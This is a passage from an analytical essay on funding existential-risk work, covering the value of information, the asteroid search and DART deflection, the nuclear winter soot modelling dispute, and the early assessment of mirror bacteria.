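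Donors who require proof before giving can also prevent anyone from obtaining it. If all donors had waited for evidence that research on AI risk was useful, there would have been little research to evaluate. Hurford's exception for donations that teach something partly answers this objection. Karnofsky took a middle position in the 2016 Open Philanthropy document. He still defended people with little time who give to GiveWell's charities, and rejected the claim that this is irrational for anyone who cares about future generations, but he was now willing to fund speculative work after a thorough investigation.

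### When it pays to find out

The value of information can justify Hurford's exception, because low confidence in a project can be a reason to investigate it even when it is also a reason not to fund it. For example, a project might be worth 50 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, while a safe alternative is worth 10. The project's expected value is 5, so a donor who knows nothing more picks the safe alternative and gets 10. With perfect information, the donor would pick the project when it would work and the safe alternative otherwise, for an expected value of 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. The information is therefore worth up to 4, almost as much as the project's own expected value of 5.

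Real studies can be wrong. The next table gives the donor's expected yield if a study is equally likely to be right whether or not the project works.

| Chance that the study is right | Expected yield | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 | 4 |
| 90% | 12.7 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 11.4 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 10.1 | 0.1 |
| 60% | 10 | 0 |

Below about 69 per cent, the study is worthless. A favourable result would raise the project's expected value, but not above 10, so the donor would pick the safe alternative whatever the study found.

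Karnofsky worried in the 2011 post that people who acted on expected values would see no reason to fund sceptical inquiry into their favourite projects. They would see a reason if they counted the value of information. If a project had an even chance of being worth 50 or nothing, and a safe alternative was worth 10, a donor would fund the project without further study and get 25 on average. With perfect information, the donor would get 30 on average, because they could switch to the safe alternative whenever the project was going to fail.

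Existential-risk work offers such information on some questions but not others. Outsiders can check whether a group's accounts are in order and whether relevant experts accept its arguments. Engineers can test some safety measures on existing software. One idea in the 2011 exchange with Tallinn was a "tripwire", a hidden mechanism that shuts down an AI when its behaviour departs from expected norms. A programmer could find out whether a tripwire works on today's systems, but, as noted in the exchange, it is unknown how far those systems differ from the ones for which people might eventually need it.

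Donors care most about whether humanity survives, but that outcome gives almost no feedback on whether a programme worked, and extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. Suppose a programme would cut the annual risk of extinction from 0.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent if it worked. Humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving the next century if the programme worked and 82 per cent if it failed. Someone who initially thought the programme equally likely to work or fail, and then saw humanity survive the century, should be only about 52.5 per cent confident that it had worked.

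In 2012 Karnofsky suggested that groups like the institute create feedback for themselves by seeking endorsements from impressive people or developing harmless inventions that could succeed commercially. A profitable invention would have shown that the staff were capable, which he had good reason to doubt at the time. It would have been much weaker evidence that a theory of Friendliness would keep a superhuman machine safe. If commercial success correctly predicted whether the theory would do so only 60 per cent of the time, it would not help the donor in the table.

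## Asteroids: a neglected risk that was then measured

In 2012 a donor had no good way to test whether the Singularity Institute's research would make anyone safer. The risk from asteroids is much easier to check because they follow predictable orbits. Once astronomers have tracked an asteroid for long enough, they can calculate whether it will hit the Earth in the next few centuries. Hardly anyone was looking for asteroids before the 1990s. By 2011 astronomers had found more than 90% of those large enough to do worldwide damage, and none of those they had found was on course to hit the Earth.

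### Fewer than a dozen searchers

Astronomers in Heidelberg discovered Apollo, the first asteroid known to cross the Earth's orbit, in 1932, but lost track of it until 1973. Regular searches began only in the 1970s, according to *History and Current Programs*, a chapter of Morrison's *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992), which NASA produced at the request of Congress. By the early 1990s, two teams shared a small telescope at Palomar Observatory in California. Another team searched photographs that a telescope in Australia was already taking for a general sky survey, and the Spacewatch project in Arizona used an electronic detector instead of film. Worldwide, the work employed the equivalent of fewer than a dozen full-time workers.

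The chapter also estimated that with about $1 million for equipment and another $1 million a year, the photographic teams could have raised their discoveries from about 20 a year to 100. Step 3 of the argument predicts opportunities like this in a neglected field, and in this case people who knew the work had already estimated the cost.

Interest had been building since 1980, when Luis Alvarez and colleagues proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. NASA held a workshop on the danger the following year. When the asteroid 1989 FC passed close to the Earth, the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics responded by recommending studies of how to find such objects faster and stop them from hitting the Earth, according to the 1992 report's *Introduction*. In 1994 the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter, and Astronomy (2025) dates formal planetary defence from that event. In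 1998 Congress set the goal of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 kilometre within ten years.

Lack of experience leads people to neglect dangers like asteroid impacts. The near miss and the collision on Jupiter seem to have made up for some of that lack, though the scientific work came first. Few other existential risks are demonstrated so clearly without anyone getting hurt.

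### Counting the large ones

In 1992 *The Spaceguard Survey* estimated that there were about 2,000 near-Earth asteroids over 1 kilometre across, of which astronomers knew of fewer than 200. By January 2002 the number found had reached 587, including more than 100 discovered in the previous year (Harris and Morrison, *NEO News*, 2002). NASA missed the 2008 deadline but had met the goal by September 2011, when 911 of an estimated 981 (93 per cent) had been found, according to Coefficient Giving's *Detection of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2013).

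In the latest count, NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025), 874 asteroids of 1 kilometre or more have been found and about 50 have not, so the search is about 95 per cent complete. The number found is lower than in 2011, presumably because better measurements have shown that some of those counted then are smaller than 1 kilometre.

Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids are missing from their catalogue by checking it against a new sample. If a new telescope detects 100 large asteroids and 93 are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is probably about 93 per cent complete. This inference fails if every telescope misses the same asteroids, and all ground-based telescopes have trouble detecting asteroids in the direction of the Sun. NASA (2026) expects to find some of these with NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that was still under construction in October 2026.

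Between 1992 and 2025, the estimated number of undiscovered large asteroids fell from at least 1,800 to about 50, a factor of about 36. Part of the drop came from revising the estimated total from 2,000 to about 924. With the revised total, astronomers in 1992 would have estimated that about 720 were undiscovered. The revision therefore accounts for a factor of about 2.5, and the search for a factor of about 14.

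### How far the risk fell

In a 2014 post, Berger used this count to estimate the risk of an impact. He started with a 2010 report by the US National Research Council, which put the annual chance of an impact large enough for a "possible global catastrophe" at 1 in 700,000, or about 1 in 7,000 per century. Since none of the 93 per cent of asteroids already found was on course to hit the Earth, the remaining risk came from the other 7 per cent. That left 7 per cent of 1 in 7,000, or 1 in 100,000 per century.

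The same calculation with the 2025 count gives about 1 in 130,000. The next table adds two estimates for comets, which are harder to detect.

| Source of risk | Chance of a possible global catastrophe per century |
|---|---|
| Large asteroids, if nobody had searched | 1 in 7,000 |
| Large asteroids, with 93 per cent found | 1 in 100,000 |
| Large asteroids, with 95 per cent found | 1 in 130,000 |
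| Comets, at 1 per cent of the original asteroid risk | 1 in 700,000 |
| Comets, at Vaclav Smil's upper limit | 1 in 50,000 |

The lower comet figure follows from a claim, quoted by Coefficient Giving, that long-period comets pose only about 1 per cent of the threat from near-Earth asteroids. For the higher one, Berger cites the scientist Vaclav Smil, who gives a probability likely below 0.001 per cent over 50 years. Adding the comets to the 2025 asteroid figure gives a total between about 1 in 110,000 and 1 in 36,000. If the true comet figure is near Smil's limit, comets are now the larger danger, and a better catalogue of asteroids would not reduce that danger. A large asteroid typically passes the Earth many times before it hits, but *The Spaceguard Survey* warned that a new comet on a long orbit would leave much less time to respond.

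The asteroid figures are probably a little high, because the largest asteroids are the easiest to see and the undiscovered ones are likely to be near the 1-kilometre limit. The figures also cover possible global catastrophes, not just extinction. Impacts as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happen about once in 100 million years, and NASA believes it has found every near-Earth asteroid of that size. The existential risk must be lower than the figures in the table, but few researchers have tried to estimate by how much.

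Estimates of expected deaths also fell. Coefficient Giving quotes an older estimate of perhaps 3,000 deaths a year on average, nearly all from very rare giant impacts. In 2003 NASA forecast about 150 a year by 2008, within a range of 36 to 813. The National Research Council's figure in 2010 was 91, and in 2012 Alan Harris, who produced that figure, suggested 64. Discoveries explain only part of the fall. The 2010 estimate assumed that astronomers had found 85 per cent of the large asteroids, which would have reduced 3,000 deaths to 450 if the undiscovered ones were typical. The rest of the fall presumably came from astronomers having found a larger share of the very largest asteroids, and from changed assumptions about how many asteroids there are and how much damage they do.

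### What the money buys now

Around 2013 the United States spent about $20 million a year on detection, and GiveWell cited asteroids as evidence that odd-sounding risks can attract money. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) sets out $304.2 million for planetary defence, about fifteen times as much, of which $266.3 million is for the NEO Surveyor telescope. Other planetary defence work gets $37.9 million, slightly less than the $41.0 million in the earlier year listed. This is consistent with Longreads' *What happens once we spot the asteroid that will hit Earth* (2025), which reports that the White House had proposed cutting money for detection. Under the budget plan, the total falls to around $80 million a year after the telescope is finished.

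In May 2026 a congressional committee approved $283.7 million for the telescope for the next fiscal year (AGU, 2026). But in mid-November Congress had still not settled NASA's budget (The Planetary Society, *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026*).

Most of this money is for finding smaller asteroids. In 2005 Congress set a second goal, to find 90 per cent of those wider than 140 metres by 2020. By August 2025 NASA had found 11,373, about 45 per cent of the estimated total, and estimated that about 14,000 remained. Asteroids between about 100 and 300 metres wide could cause serious regional damage, according to GPS Daily's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered!*, but they would not threaten civilisation. Planetary defence therefore became much less neglected after most of the known existential risk from asteroids had gone. A donor who counted the whole $304 million as spending on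 existential risk would badly overstate how well funded that work is, though the remaining existential risk from asteroids is also very small.

### Deflecting an asteroid

Warning of an asteroid impact is more useful if the asteroid can be deflected, but until 2022 nobody had tried to change an asteroid's path. On 26 September that year NASA's DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Neither was a danger to the Earth. The collision, at more than 22,000 kilometres an hour, shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by 33 minutes, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026). That is nearly 5 per cent, much more than scientists had predicted. In March 2026 NASA announced that the impact had also changed the pair's orbit around the Sun, according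 to Engadget's *NASA's DART mission left a stadium-sized crater in an asteroid*.

The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft has since gone to examine the impact's effects. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) reports its first results, including a crater as wide as Dimorphos and hundreds of boulders orbiting the pair of asteroids. Dimorphos is also tumbling chaotically. Hera still has to measure Dimorphos's mass, which will help researchers work out how much momentum the collision transferred and how other asteroids might respond.

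DART is good evidence that people can deflect an asteroid large enough to destroy a city, but weaker evidence that they can deflect one large enough to cause a global catastrophe. An asteroid 1 kilometre wide with the same density as Dimorphos would have about 290 times its mass, so the same collision would change its speed only about 1/290 as much. Early warning partly makes up for this, because a change in speed of one centimetre a second adds up to about 6,300 kilometres over twenty years, roughly the Earth's radius, even before counting other effects on the orbit. But The Washington Times (2026) reports that humanity currently has no way to deflect a threatening asteroid, because no spacecraft is ready for launch despite the successful test.

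### The alarm over 2024 YR4

The asteroid 2024 YR4 tested a different part of the system. Early in 2025 the estimated chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to about 3 per cent, then fell to almost zero. It was astronomers' first case of this kind since Apophis two decades earlier, according to ESA's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026). They issued an alert and observed the asteroid with the James Webb Space Telescope. At about 60 metres across, it was the smallest object the telescope had imaged, according to *Astronomy*.

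A rise and then a collapse in the estimated chance of impact is a normal result of careful tracking, though it can look like a false alarm. Suppose the possible paths at first cover a strip 100 times as wide as the Earth, with the Earth somewhere inside it. The chance of a hit is then about 1 per cent. New observations narrow the strip to a third of its width. Two times in three, the Earth is now outside the strip and the chance falls to zero. Otherwise, it rises to about 3 per cent. Early estimates are uncertain even when nobody has made a mistake, and the next observation can raise or lower them.

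The episode shows that astronomers can find a small asteroid, warn governments and settle the question within months. But they still detect others very late. Two of the three closest near misses ever detected happened in 2025, when small asteroids came within 500 kilometres of the Earth's surface.

### What the early search was worth

The search for large asteroids has removed most of the reason to keep searching. The early work was still worthwhile, even though it found nothing on course to hit Earth. Before the search, there was about a 1 in 7,500 chance that one of the large asteroids astronomers went on to find would hit within a century. Only a search could show whether one would, and either result was useful. Finding one on course could have given people decades to prepare, and finding none meant that nobody had to pay for a mission to deflect one.

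A rough calculation of the return on searching for large asteroids assumes that the search cost $200 million, or $20 million a year for ten years. This is probably too high, since the search began with so few people. The calculation also assumes that the search covers 93 per cent of the danger and that people can prevent half the deaths from any impact they foresee. With the old estimate of 3,000 expected deaths a year, the search would save about 140,000 lives in expectation over a century, at about $1,400 each, even ignoring future generations. If the true risk before the search was nearer 600 deaths a year, as the later estimates might suggest, the cost would be about $7,000 per life, roughly what the Against Malaria Foundation needed to save one.

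The next stage of the search looks much less cost-effective. In 2010 the National Research Council thought that $50 million a year, or about $1 billion in total, would be enough to find 90 per cent of the asteroids over 140 metres by 2030. With 91 expected deaths a year and the same 50 per cent success rate, saving a life would cost over $240,000. Even on the less favourable estimate of the early risk, the value of another dollar had fallen by a factor of more than 30. The smaller asteroids also do not threaten extinction.

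*Shallow Report on Asteroids* (Tan, 2022) estimates that lobbying for asteroid defence is about twice as cost-effective as a GiveWell top charity, although Tan had expected to find that the remaining work was poor value. The result depends heavily on the assumed costs and on counting government money as much less costly than donors' money. Like Berger's argument about biosecurity, this is an argument about leverage, and it could hold even though the search for asteroids has reached steeply diminishing returns. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) recommends that astronomers keep searching after they meet their targets, because collisions can put asteroids on new orbits. That is a good reason to keep watching, but a much weaker reason to expand the search for large asteroids.

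Asteroids are an unusually easy risk to study. Craters on the Earth and the Moon record past impacts, so researchers could estimate how often impacts occur before the search began. Astronomers can also count asteroids and predict each one's path, so the search could both lower the estimated risk and make the estimate more certain. Researchers studying nuclear war or engineered pathogens have no comparable list of objects to check, and those dangers depend on people, who may change their plans in response to published research.

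## Nuclear winter: a question left to a few modelling groups

Nuclear winter is a cooling of the Earth by smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war. Researchers have no observations of it comparable to the asteroid counts that lowered astronomers' estimates of the danger from impacts. Only two cities have suffered a nuclear attack, each with a single bomb, and nobody was measuring soot in the upper atmosphere at the time. The estimates therefore come from computer models, and until 2018 nearly all the models of a war between smaller nuclear powers used one group's figure for the amount of soot.

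### From burning cities to lost harvests

The proposed mechanism has five steps:

1. Heat from the explosion starts fires across several square kilometres of a city. With enough fuel and little wind, they may merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and sends up a single column of smoke.
2. The fires produce black carbon, or soot, which absorbs sunlight.
3. The column carries soot to the top of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Sunlight then heats the soot and the air around it, and both rise further, into the stratosphere. Rain washes soot out of the troposphere within days or weeks, but no rain falls in the stratosphere, so soot can stay there for years.
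4. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight, which cools the surface. It also heats the stratosphere, which destroys ozone.
5. Cold, frost and drought reduce harvests, even in countries far from the war.

If step 3 fails, steps 4 and 5 hardly happen, however many cities burn. Most of the current dispute is about the first three steps.

### The 1983 study and the early dispute

*Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (Toon, Robock and Turco, 2008) describes valuable contributions to the subject by three independent groups in the early 1980s. Paul Crutzen and John Birks proposed that smoke from a global nuclear war would severely damage the environment in the short term. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Carl Sagan and two colleagues extended this idea in a 1983 paper in *Science*. They estimated that land temperatures could fall to between −15°C and −25°C after a war of several thousand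 megatons.

The 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no oceans to supply heat and no winds to carry it, so it probably overestimated the cooling. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and argued in 1986 that the cooling would be much milder, more like autumn than winter. But the atmosphere in the three-dimensional models of the time ended too low for smoke to rise as far as it should, so the smoke disappeared too soon and the cold ended too early.

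In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disturb the climate over a much wider region, but the smoke stayed too low to do so. The fires showed that a great deal of soot can fail to reach the stratosphere, although scattered oil fires in a desert are a poor guide to how smoke from a burning city would behave.

By then few people were still working on the question. Johns Hopkins APL's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024), a report from a university laboratory that does much defence research, attributes the loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also to impractical policy proposals and a "problematic mixture of science and politics". These reasons have little to do with whether the theory was right. Research on the question made little progress for more than fifteen years, while climate models improved greatly.

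### The revival in 2007

*Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007) examined a smaller war, in which India and Pakistan each drop 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs (15 kilotons each) on the other's largest cities. Together they have less than 0.03 per cent of the explosive power of the world's arsenals. The researchers put 5 million tonnes of soot into a NASA climate model, at a height of roughly 9 to 13 kilometres.

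In the model, the soot rose almost to the top of the stratosphere. The global average surface temperature was 1.25°C lower for several years and still 0.5°C lower after a decade. Rainfall dropped by about a tenth. The cooling was smaller than in the 1980s simulations of a superpower war, but it lasted longer because the newer model didn't artificially limit how high the soot could rise. With 1 million tonnes of soot, the effects after one year were about a fifth as large.

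The soot figure came from a companion paper led by Toon. His team multiplied the area that each bomb would burn (13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima) by the population density and an estimate of the burnable material per person. They then allowed for the share of material that would burn, the soot it would give off and the share of soot that rain would remove at once. They had little data on fuel in South Asian cities, so they halved figures from richer countries. This gave a range of 1 to 5 million tonnes, and the main simulation used 5 million.

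The revival used better models but involved many of the same people. Turco and Toon had co-written the 1983 paper. Georgiy Stenchikov, one of Robock's co-authors, had published a Soviet study the same year, and Robock had joined the debate in 1984.

Later studies seemed to confirm the result. In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014), Mills, Toon and colleagues used a more complete model and found cooling that lasted more than 25 years. In their simulation, frosts shortened growing seasons by 10 to 40 days for five years, and ozone over populated areas fell by 20 to 50 per cent. A Swiss group led by Andrea Stenke had already reached similar conclusions with what Mills and colleagues called "a third independent model".

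The three models did differ in how much soot remained after ten years, with 1.1 million tonnes in the main simulations by Mills and colleagues, 0.54 million in Robock's and only 0.07 to 0.14 million in Stenke's. But all three groups started with the same 5 million tonnes of soot in the air. Each group tested how sunlight lifts the soot and how the soot cools the surface, but none tested whether burning cities would produce that much soot or how high the smoke column would carry it. If nine tenths of the variance in their errors came from the shared soot figure, the three studies would count as about 1.07 independent studies under the formula for correlated estimates.

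### A second estimate of the soot

The next group worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first nuclear weapons. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) simulated the fireball, the spread of the flames and the rise of the smoke for the same war. They got about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below Toon's figure, but the vast majority never rose above about 12 kilometres, and rain soon removed most of it. The effects on global temperature were much smaller than in the earlier studies and statistically significant only in the first five years. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

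The Los Alamos team also ran its climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot between 9 and 13 kilometres, as the earlier studies had, and got a similar cooling, so the two sides agree fairly well about what soot does once it is high up. The table compares the Los Alamos study with the earlier work. For the earlier work, the cooling figure comes from Robock, and the other figures come from the later, more detailed simulation by Mills and colleagues.

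| | Robock, Toon and Mills | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|
| Soot put into the climate model | 5 million tonnes | about 3.7 million tonnes |
| Starting height | 9 to 13 km | mostly below 9 km |
| Soot reaching the stratosphere | about 3.5 million tonnes | about 0.2 million tonnes |
| Time for the soot to fall to 37 per cent | more than 8 years | about 4 years |
| Global cooling | 1.25°C for several years | hard to tell from normal variation after the first few years |

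The 0.2 million tonne figure is an outside calculation from one Los Alamos run, in which about 6 per cent of the soot reached the stratosphere. If it is roughly right, the two sides' estimates differ by a factor of less than two for the soot the fires produce, but by a factor of about 18 for the soot that lasts.

### The exchange of 2019

Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen published a criticism the following year. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) summarises their main complaint, which was that Los Alamos had simulated a fire in the wrong kind of city. The laboratory was reluctant to pick a foreign city as a target, so it used data from a suburb of Atlanta, Georgia, which has much less to burn.

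| Place | Fuel per square metre |
|---|---|
| Atlanta suburb, the 13 km² nearest the explosion | 1.4 kg |
| Atlanta suburb, the whole simulated area | 9 kg |
| Minimum for a firestorm | 40 kg |
| Hamburg in the Second World War | 120 to 470 kg |
| Toon's estimates for 50 Indian and Pakistani targets | 126 to 945 kg |

They also objected that the simulated air was stable and dry. In moist air, a large fire can create its own storm cloud, and water condensing in the cloud releases heat that lifts the smoke higher. Finally, the simulation covered only 40 minutes, while the fires in Hiroshima, Hamburg and Tokyo burned for many hours.

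In the *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner and three colleagues accepted that their simulation had not produced a firestorm and that the effect of clouds needs more research. But they argued that a firestorm is unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because most buildings there are concrete, and the blast would knock many of them down into rubble that would smother the flames. They thought a short simulation was enough because light materials such as paper burn first and produce most of the soot that can reach the upper atmosphere. They added that clouds might not help the soot rise, since clouds also produce rain.

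They also ran new simulations with more fuel. Raising the fuel load to 40 kilograms per square metre only doubled the soot, and raising it to 720 kilograms increased the soot about sixfold, because the fire ran short of oxygen. They added that their original soot figure was probably 10 to 100 times too high, because they had assumed that all the burned fuel turned into soot. The similar totals of 3.7 and 5 million tonnes are therefore partly a coincidence, since the Los Alamos simulation burned much less fuel but counted all of it as soot.

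Fuel alone does not explain the disagreement. In the Los Alamos run with the most fuel, about 1.5 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere, according to the same outside calculation. Scaling Robock's result down to that amount gives a cooling of about 0.4°C, a third of his figure, even before any correction for too much soot. The most important assumption is that a burning city sends most of its soot above the rain. Robock and Toon based this on the great fires of the Second World War and on forest fires, whereas Los Alamos tried to calculate the share and got a different answer. That share depends largely on how much there is to burn, but also on rubble, moisture and rain.

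Climate models also differ in how they treat rain. In simulations by Robock and colleagues, about half of the soot reached the stratosphere even when it was released only one or two kilometres up. In the Los Alamos simulations, rain removed 78 per cent of the low-lying soot within two months. Mills and colleagues noted that the NASA model treats fresh soot as water-repellent at first, so rain removes little of it. In their own model, rain removed about a quarter to a third of the soot in the first four months.

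Real fires have not settled the matter. Robock's side pointed to the 2017 wildfires in British Columbia, whose smoke rose into the stratosphere. The Los Alamos team cited large forest fires as evidence that serious cooling is very unlikely. Both readings are reasonable, because forest fires have sent smoke into the stratosphere but never anything close to 5 million tonnes of soot.

### A third group

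In 2020 researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the other main American nuclear-weapons design laboratory, published *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. They simulated individual smoke plumes with a weather model and fed the results into a climate model. When the fires burned 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the soot soon washed out and had no effect on the average global climate. When 100 fires comparable to the great urban firestorms of the past each burned 160 kilograms per square metre, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. ZME Science reports cooling of 1 to 1.5°C, about the same as Robock found. The soot blocked sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier work.

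Each side is therefore roughly right about the kind of city it studied. It remains unclear which kind Lahore and Mumbai more closely resemble, and whether they would burn as Hamburg did. The Livermore result should reassure anyone who suspects that weapons laboratories produce findings that suit their sponsors, though Livermore also stressed large uncertainties about the composition of the smoke.

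Several papers published before 2018 agreed that a nuclear war would cause severe cooling, but they relied on soot estimates from one circle of researchers. Their agreement therefore supported the modelled climate response but not the soot estimates. When other groups estimated the soot themselves, the range of outcomes for the same war widened to include almost no lasting effect, which showed that the earlier range had been too narrow.

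### What the famine estimates depend on

The most widely quoted figures for deaths come from Lili Xia and colleagues, including Robock and Toon, who published them in *Nature Food* in 2022. They fed six amounts of soot into climate, crop and fishery models and estimated how many people would have no food at the end of the second year if countries stopped trading it. Four of the six cases show how much depends on the soot:

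| Soot in the atmosphere | People without food |
|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 926 million |
| 47 million tonnes | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 5.3 billion |

The largest case represents a war between the United States and Russia, and the others represent wars between India and Pakistan. The soot amounts are inputs to the study, so it adds no evidence about whether a war would produce that much soot. The smallest amount is about 25 times what reached the stratosphere in the Los Alamos run.

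Doubt about the soot lowers confidence in the expected number of deaths much more than it lowers the number itself. Someone who gives equal weight to Toon's and the Los Alamos figures for the smallest war, and assumes the Los Alamos figure would mean no famine, would expect about 128 million people to go without food instead of 255 million. The estimated benefit of preventing that famine would also halve.

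A war between the superpowers matters more for existential risk, but estimates of its effects have had less independent checking. Hess cites a 2019 estimate of 150 to 180 million tonnes of soot, again from a team that included Robock and Toon. The published exchange with Los Alamos covers only the smaller war, although Reisner told a seminar in 2019 that his recent simulations of a 100-kiloton bomb had not produced a firestorm over Los Angeles or Chicago. Even if this soot estimate is right, over a billion people would still have food in Xia's worst case. Climate models cannot show whether civilisation would recover.

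### Who did the work and who paid

Since 2007, three main groups have studied the soot from a regional war: Toon and Robock's circle, Los Alamos and Livermore. Swiss and Swedish groups have studied the climate's response, but they used Toon's soot estimates. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own in the catastrophic-risk literature, and nuclear winter is one topic on which the literature outside that field is also small.

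The money also came from few sources. The National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic science, supported the 2007 study. Open Philanthropy gave Rutgers University nearly $3 million in 2017 for further work by Robock and Toon. The Department of Energy and its National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, paid for the Los Alamos and Livermore studies.

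A reader might suspect either side of bias, because one group works for the builders of the weapons and Mills and colleagues ended their paper's summary by calling for the elimination of all nuclear weapons. Neither fact shows that anyone's physics is wrong, but both make funders without a stake in the answer valuable. Such funding has become harder to find. The MacArthur Foundation, formerly one of the largest donors to nuclear security, announced its withdrawal from the field in 2021. Its grants went mainly to policy work, so its departure probably did more harm to research on preventing nuclear war than to climate modelling.

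### Two official reviews

In its defence legislation for 2021, Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Nuclear Security Administration paid for. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) covers the effects from the explosions through to the consequences for society, but leaves out radioactive fallout. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not say how much cooling any war would cause, so it did not choose between the Los Alamos and Rutgers estimates.

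The committee found that uncertainty builds up along the causal chain and is relatively large for fires, their emissions and how people would respond. Researchers know little about how much fuel cities contain or how rubble burns. The committee also thought that many earlier studies had assumed wars too large for present arsenals, and that countries would more plausibly use about half their weapons than all. It proposed four standard scenarios, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the organisers wanted less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes.

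The committee's main recommendation was a series of model comparisons, in which separate groups run the same scenario and publish how their results differ. Climate scientists have done this for decades. The National Nuclear Security Administration would coordinate some of the preparatory work, including mapping flammable material in cities, so it would help supply the inputs for research on the effects of its own weapons.

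The United Nations began a separate review in December 2024, when the General Assembly voted to set up a scientific panel. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN, reports that 144 countries voted in favour. Only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*. China voted for the panel, and the United States, India and Pakistan abstained. The last UN study of this kind dates from 1988.

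The panel has 21 members and seven working groups, whose work will include examining existing papers. One member, Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos, co-authored the 2019 reply, so the panel includes at least one sceptic of the older estimates. Masao Tomonaga, a survivor of the Nagasaki bombing, has said he hopes to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*. None of the studies above found that, and the panel will find it harder to persuade the states that voted no if it sets out to prove it.

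The panel consulted governments and outside experts in New York on 30 April 2026, as Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) records. The panel will report in 2027.

### Measurements that would narrow the range

Hess wants surveyors to fill in some of the missing facts by visiting buildings and recording the cladding, insulation and contents that could burn. This would replace Toon's halved figures from rich countries and the Atlanta suburb with data from the cities in question. *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*, a preprint about 100 bombs used near the border between Ukraine and Russia, still estimates fuel from population, assuming roughly 7 to 15 tonnes per person.

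Experimenters could also burn modern building materials, standing and as rubble, and measure the soot and other smoke particles they give off. Scaling the results up from small samples to a city would be difficult. Aircraft and satellites could track the smoke from large fires in dry and wet weather to measure how much of it rain removes.

A test that needs fewer resources would be to run the Los Alamos fire model on wartime Hamburg or Hiroshima, where firestorms are known to have happened. If the model doesn't produce one there, its failure to produce one in Lahore is only weak evidence that Lahore wouldn't have a firestorm. Reproducing a known firestorm would greatly weaken Robock's strongest objection. Toon's method needs a similar check against soot measurements from a real fire.

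The results would matter most to donors deciding whether to prepare foods that grow with little sunlight, because they need to know how likely such darkness is. A survey of what is inside a few hundred buildings would cost very little compared with those preparations. People trying to prevent a nuclear war would probably carry on whatever the results, since Toon and colleagues estimated in 2019 that a larger war between India and Pakistan could kill up to 125 million people even without a famine.

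## Mirror life: a danger assessed late

People can study the danger of mirror bacteria only indirectly, as with nuclear winter. Almost nobody looked into it seriously until about 2019, although chemists had raised the possibility in print in 1992.

Mirror bacteria do not exist, and most experts think nobody could make one for at least ten years. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries, some of whom had hoped to make one, warned that mirror bacteria might kill a large share of the plants and animals on Earth, including people, and asked that nobody create them.

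### What a mirror organism would be

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" building blocks. A mirror organism would have all of these molecules reversed. It could not evolve from existing life, because an organism that reversed its molecules one at a time would stop working, so it could only come from a laboratory.

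Mirror molecules cannot reproduce. The body breaks them down slowly and its immune system largely ignores them, so some could make long-lasting drugs. The same properties would be dangerous in something that multiplies. Immune cells detect bacteria with receptors that fit the shapes of common bacterial molecules, as a glove fits a hand. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), the *Science* article that made the warning public, argues that these receptors would fit mirror bacteria badly, so the body might respond weakly or too late.

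Mirror bacteria might also escape much of what kills ordinary bacteria in soil and water. Viruses that infect bacteria could not reproduce in a mirror cell, which is the point the argument's supporters are surest of. Many of the tiny predators that eat bacteria would probably have trouble with mirror ones too. Mirror bacteria would have fewer nutrients to live on, but Adamala and colleagues think they could find enough. They would not have to outnumber ordinary bacteria to be dangerous. James Smith, who co-wrote the article, told 80,000 Hours that a person inhales about a million bacteria a day. If one in a hundred were a mirror bacterium, a person would inhale 10,000 of them a day.

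The evidence for this is indirect, and some of it comes from people born with immune disorders. In one disorder, a single important part of the immune system fails, and about three quarters of patients die before age ten without a bone marrow transplant. The argument is weaker for other species. Plants rely more on physical barriers, and some fish have unusual sets of receptors that might happen to work, so Smith expects some species to cope.

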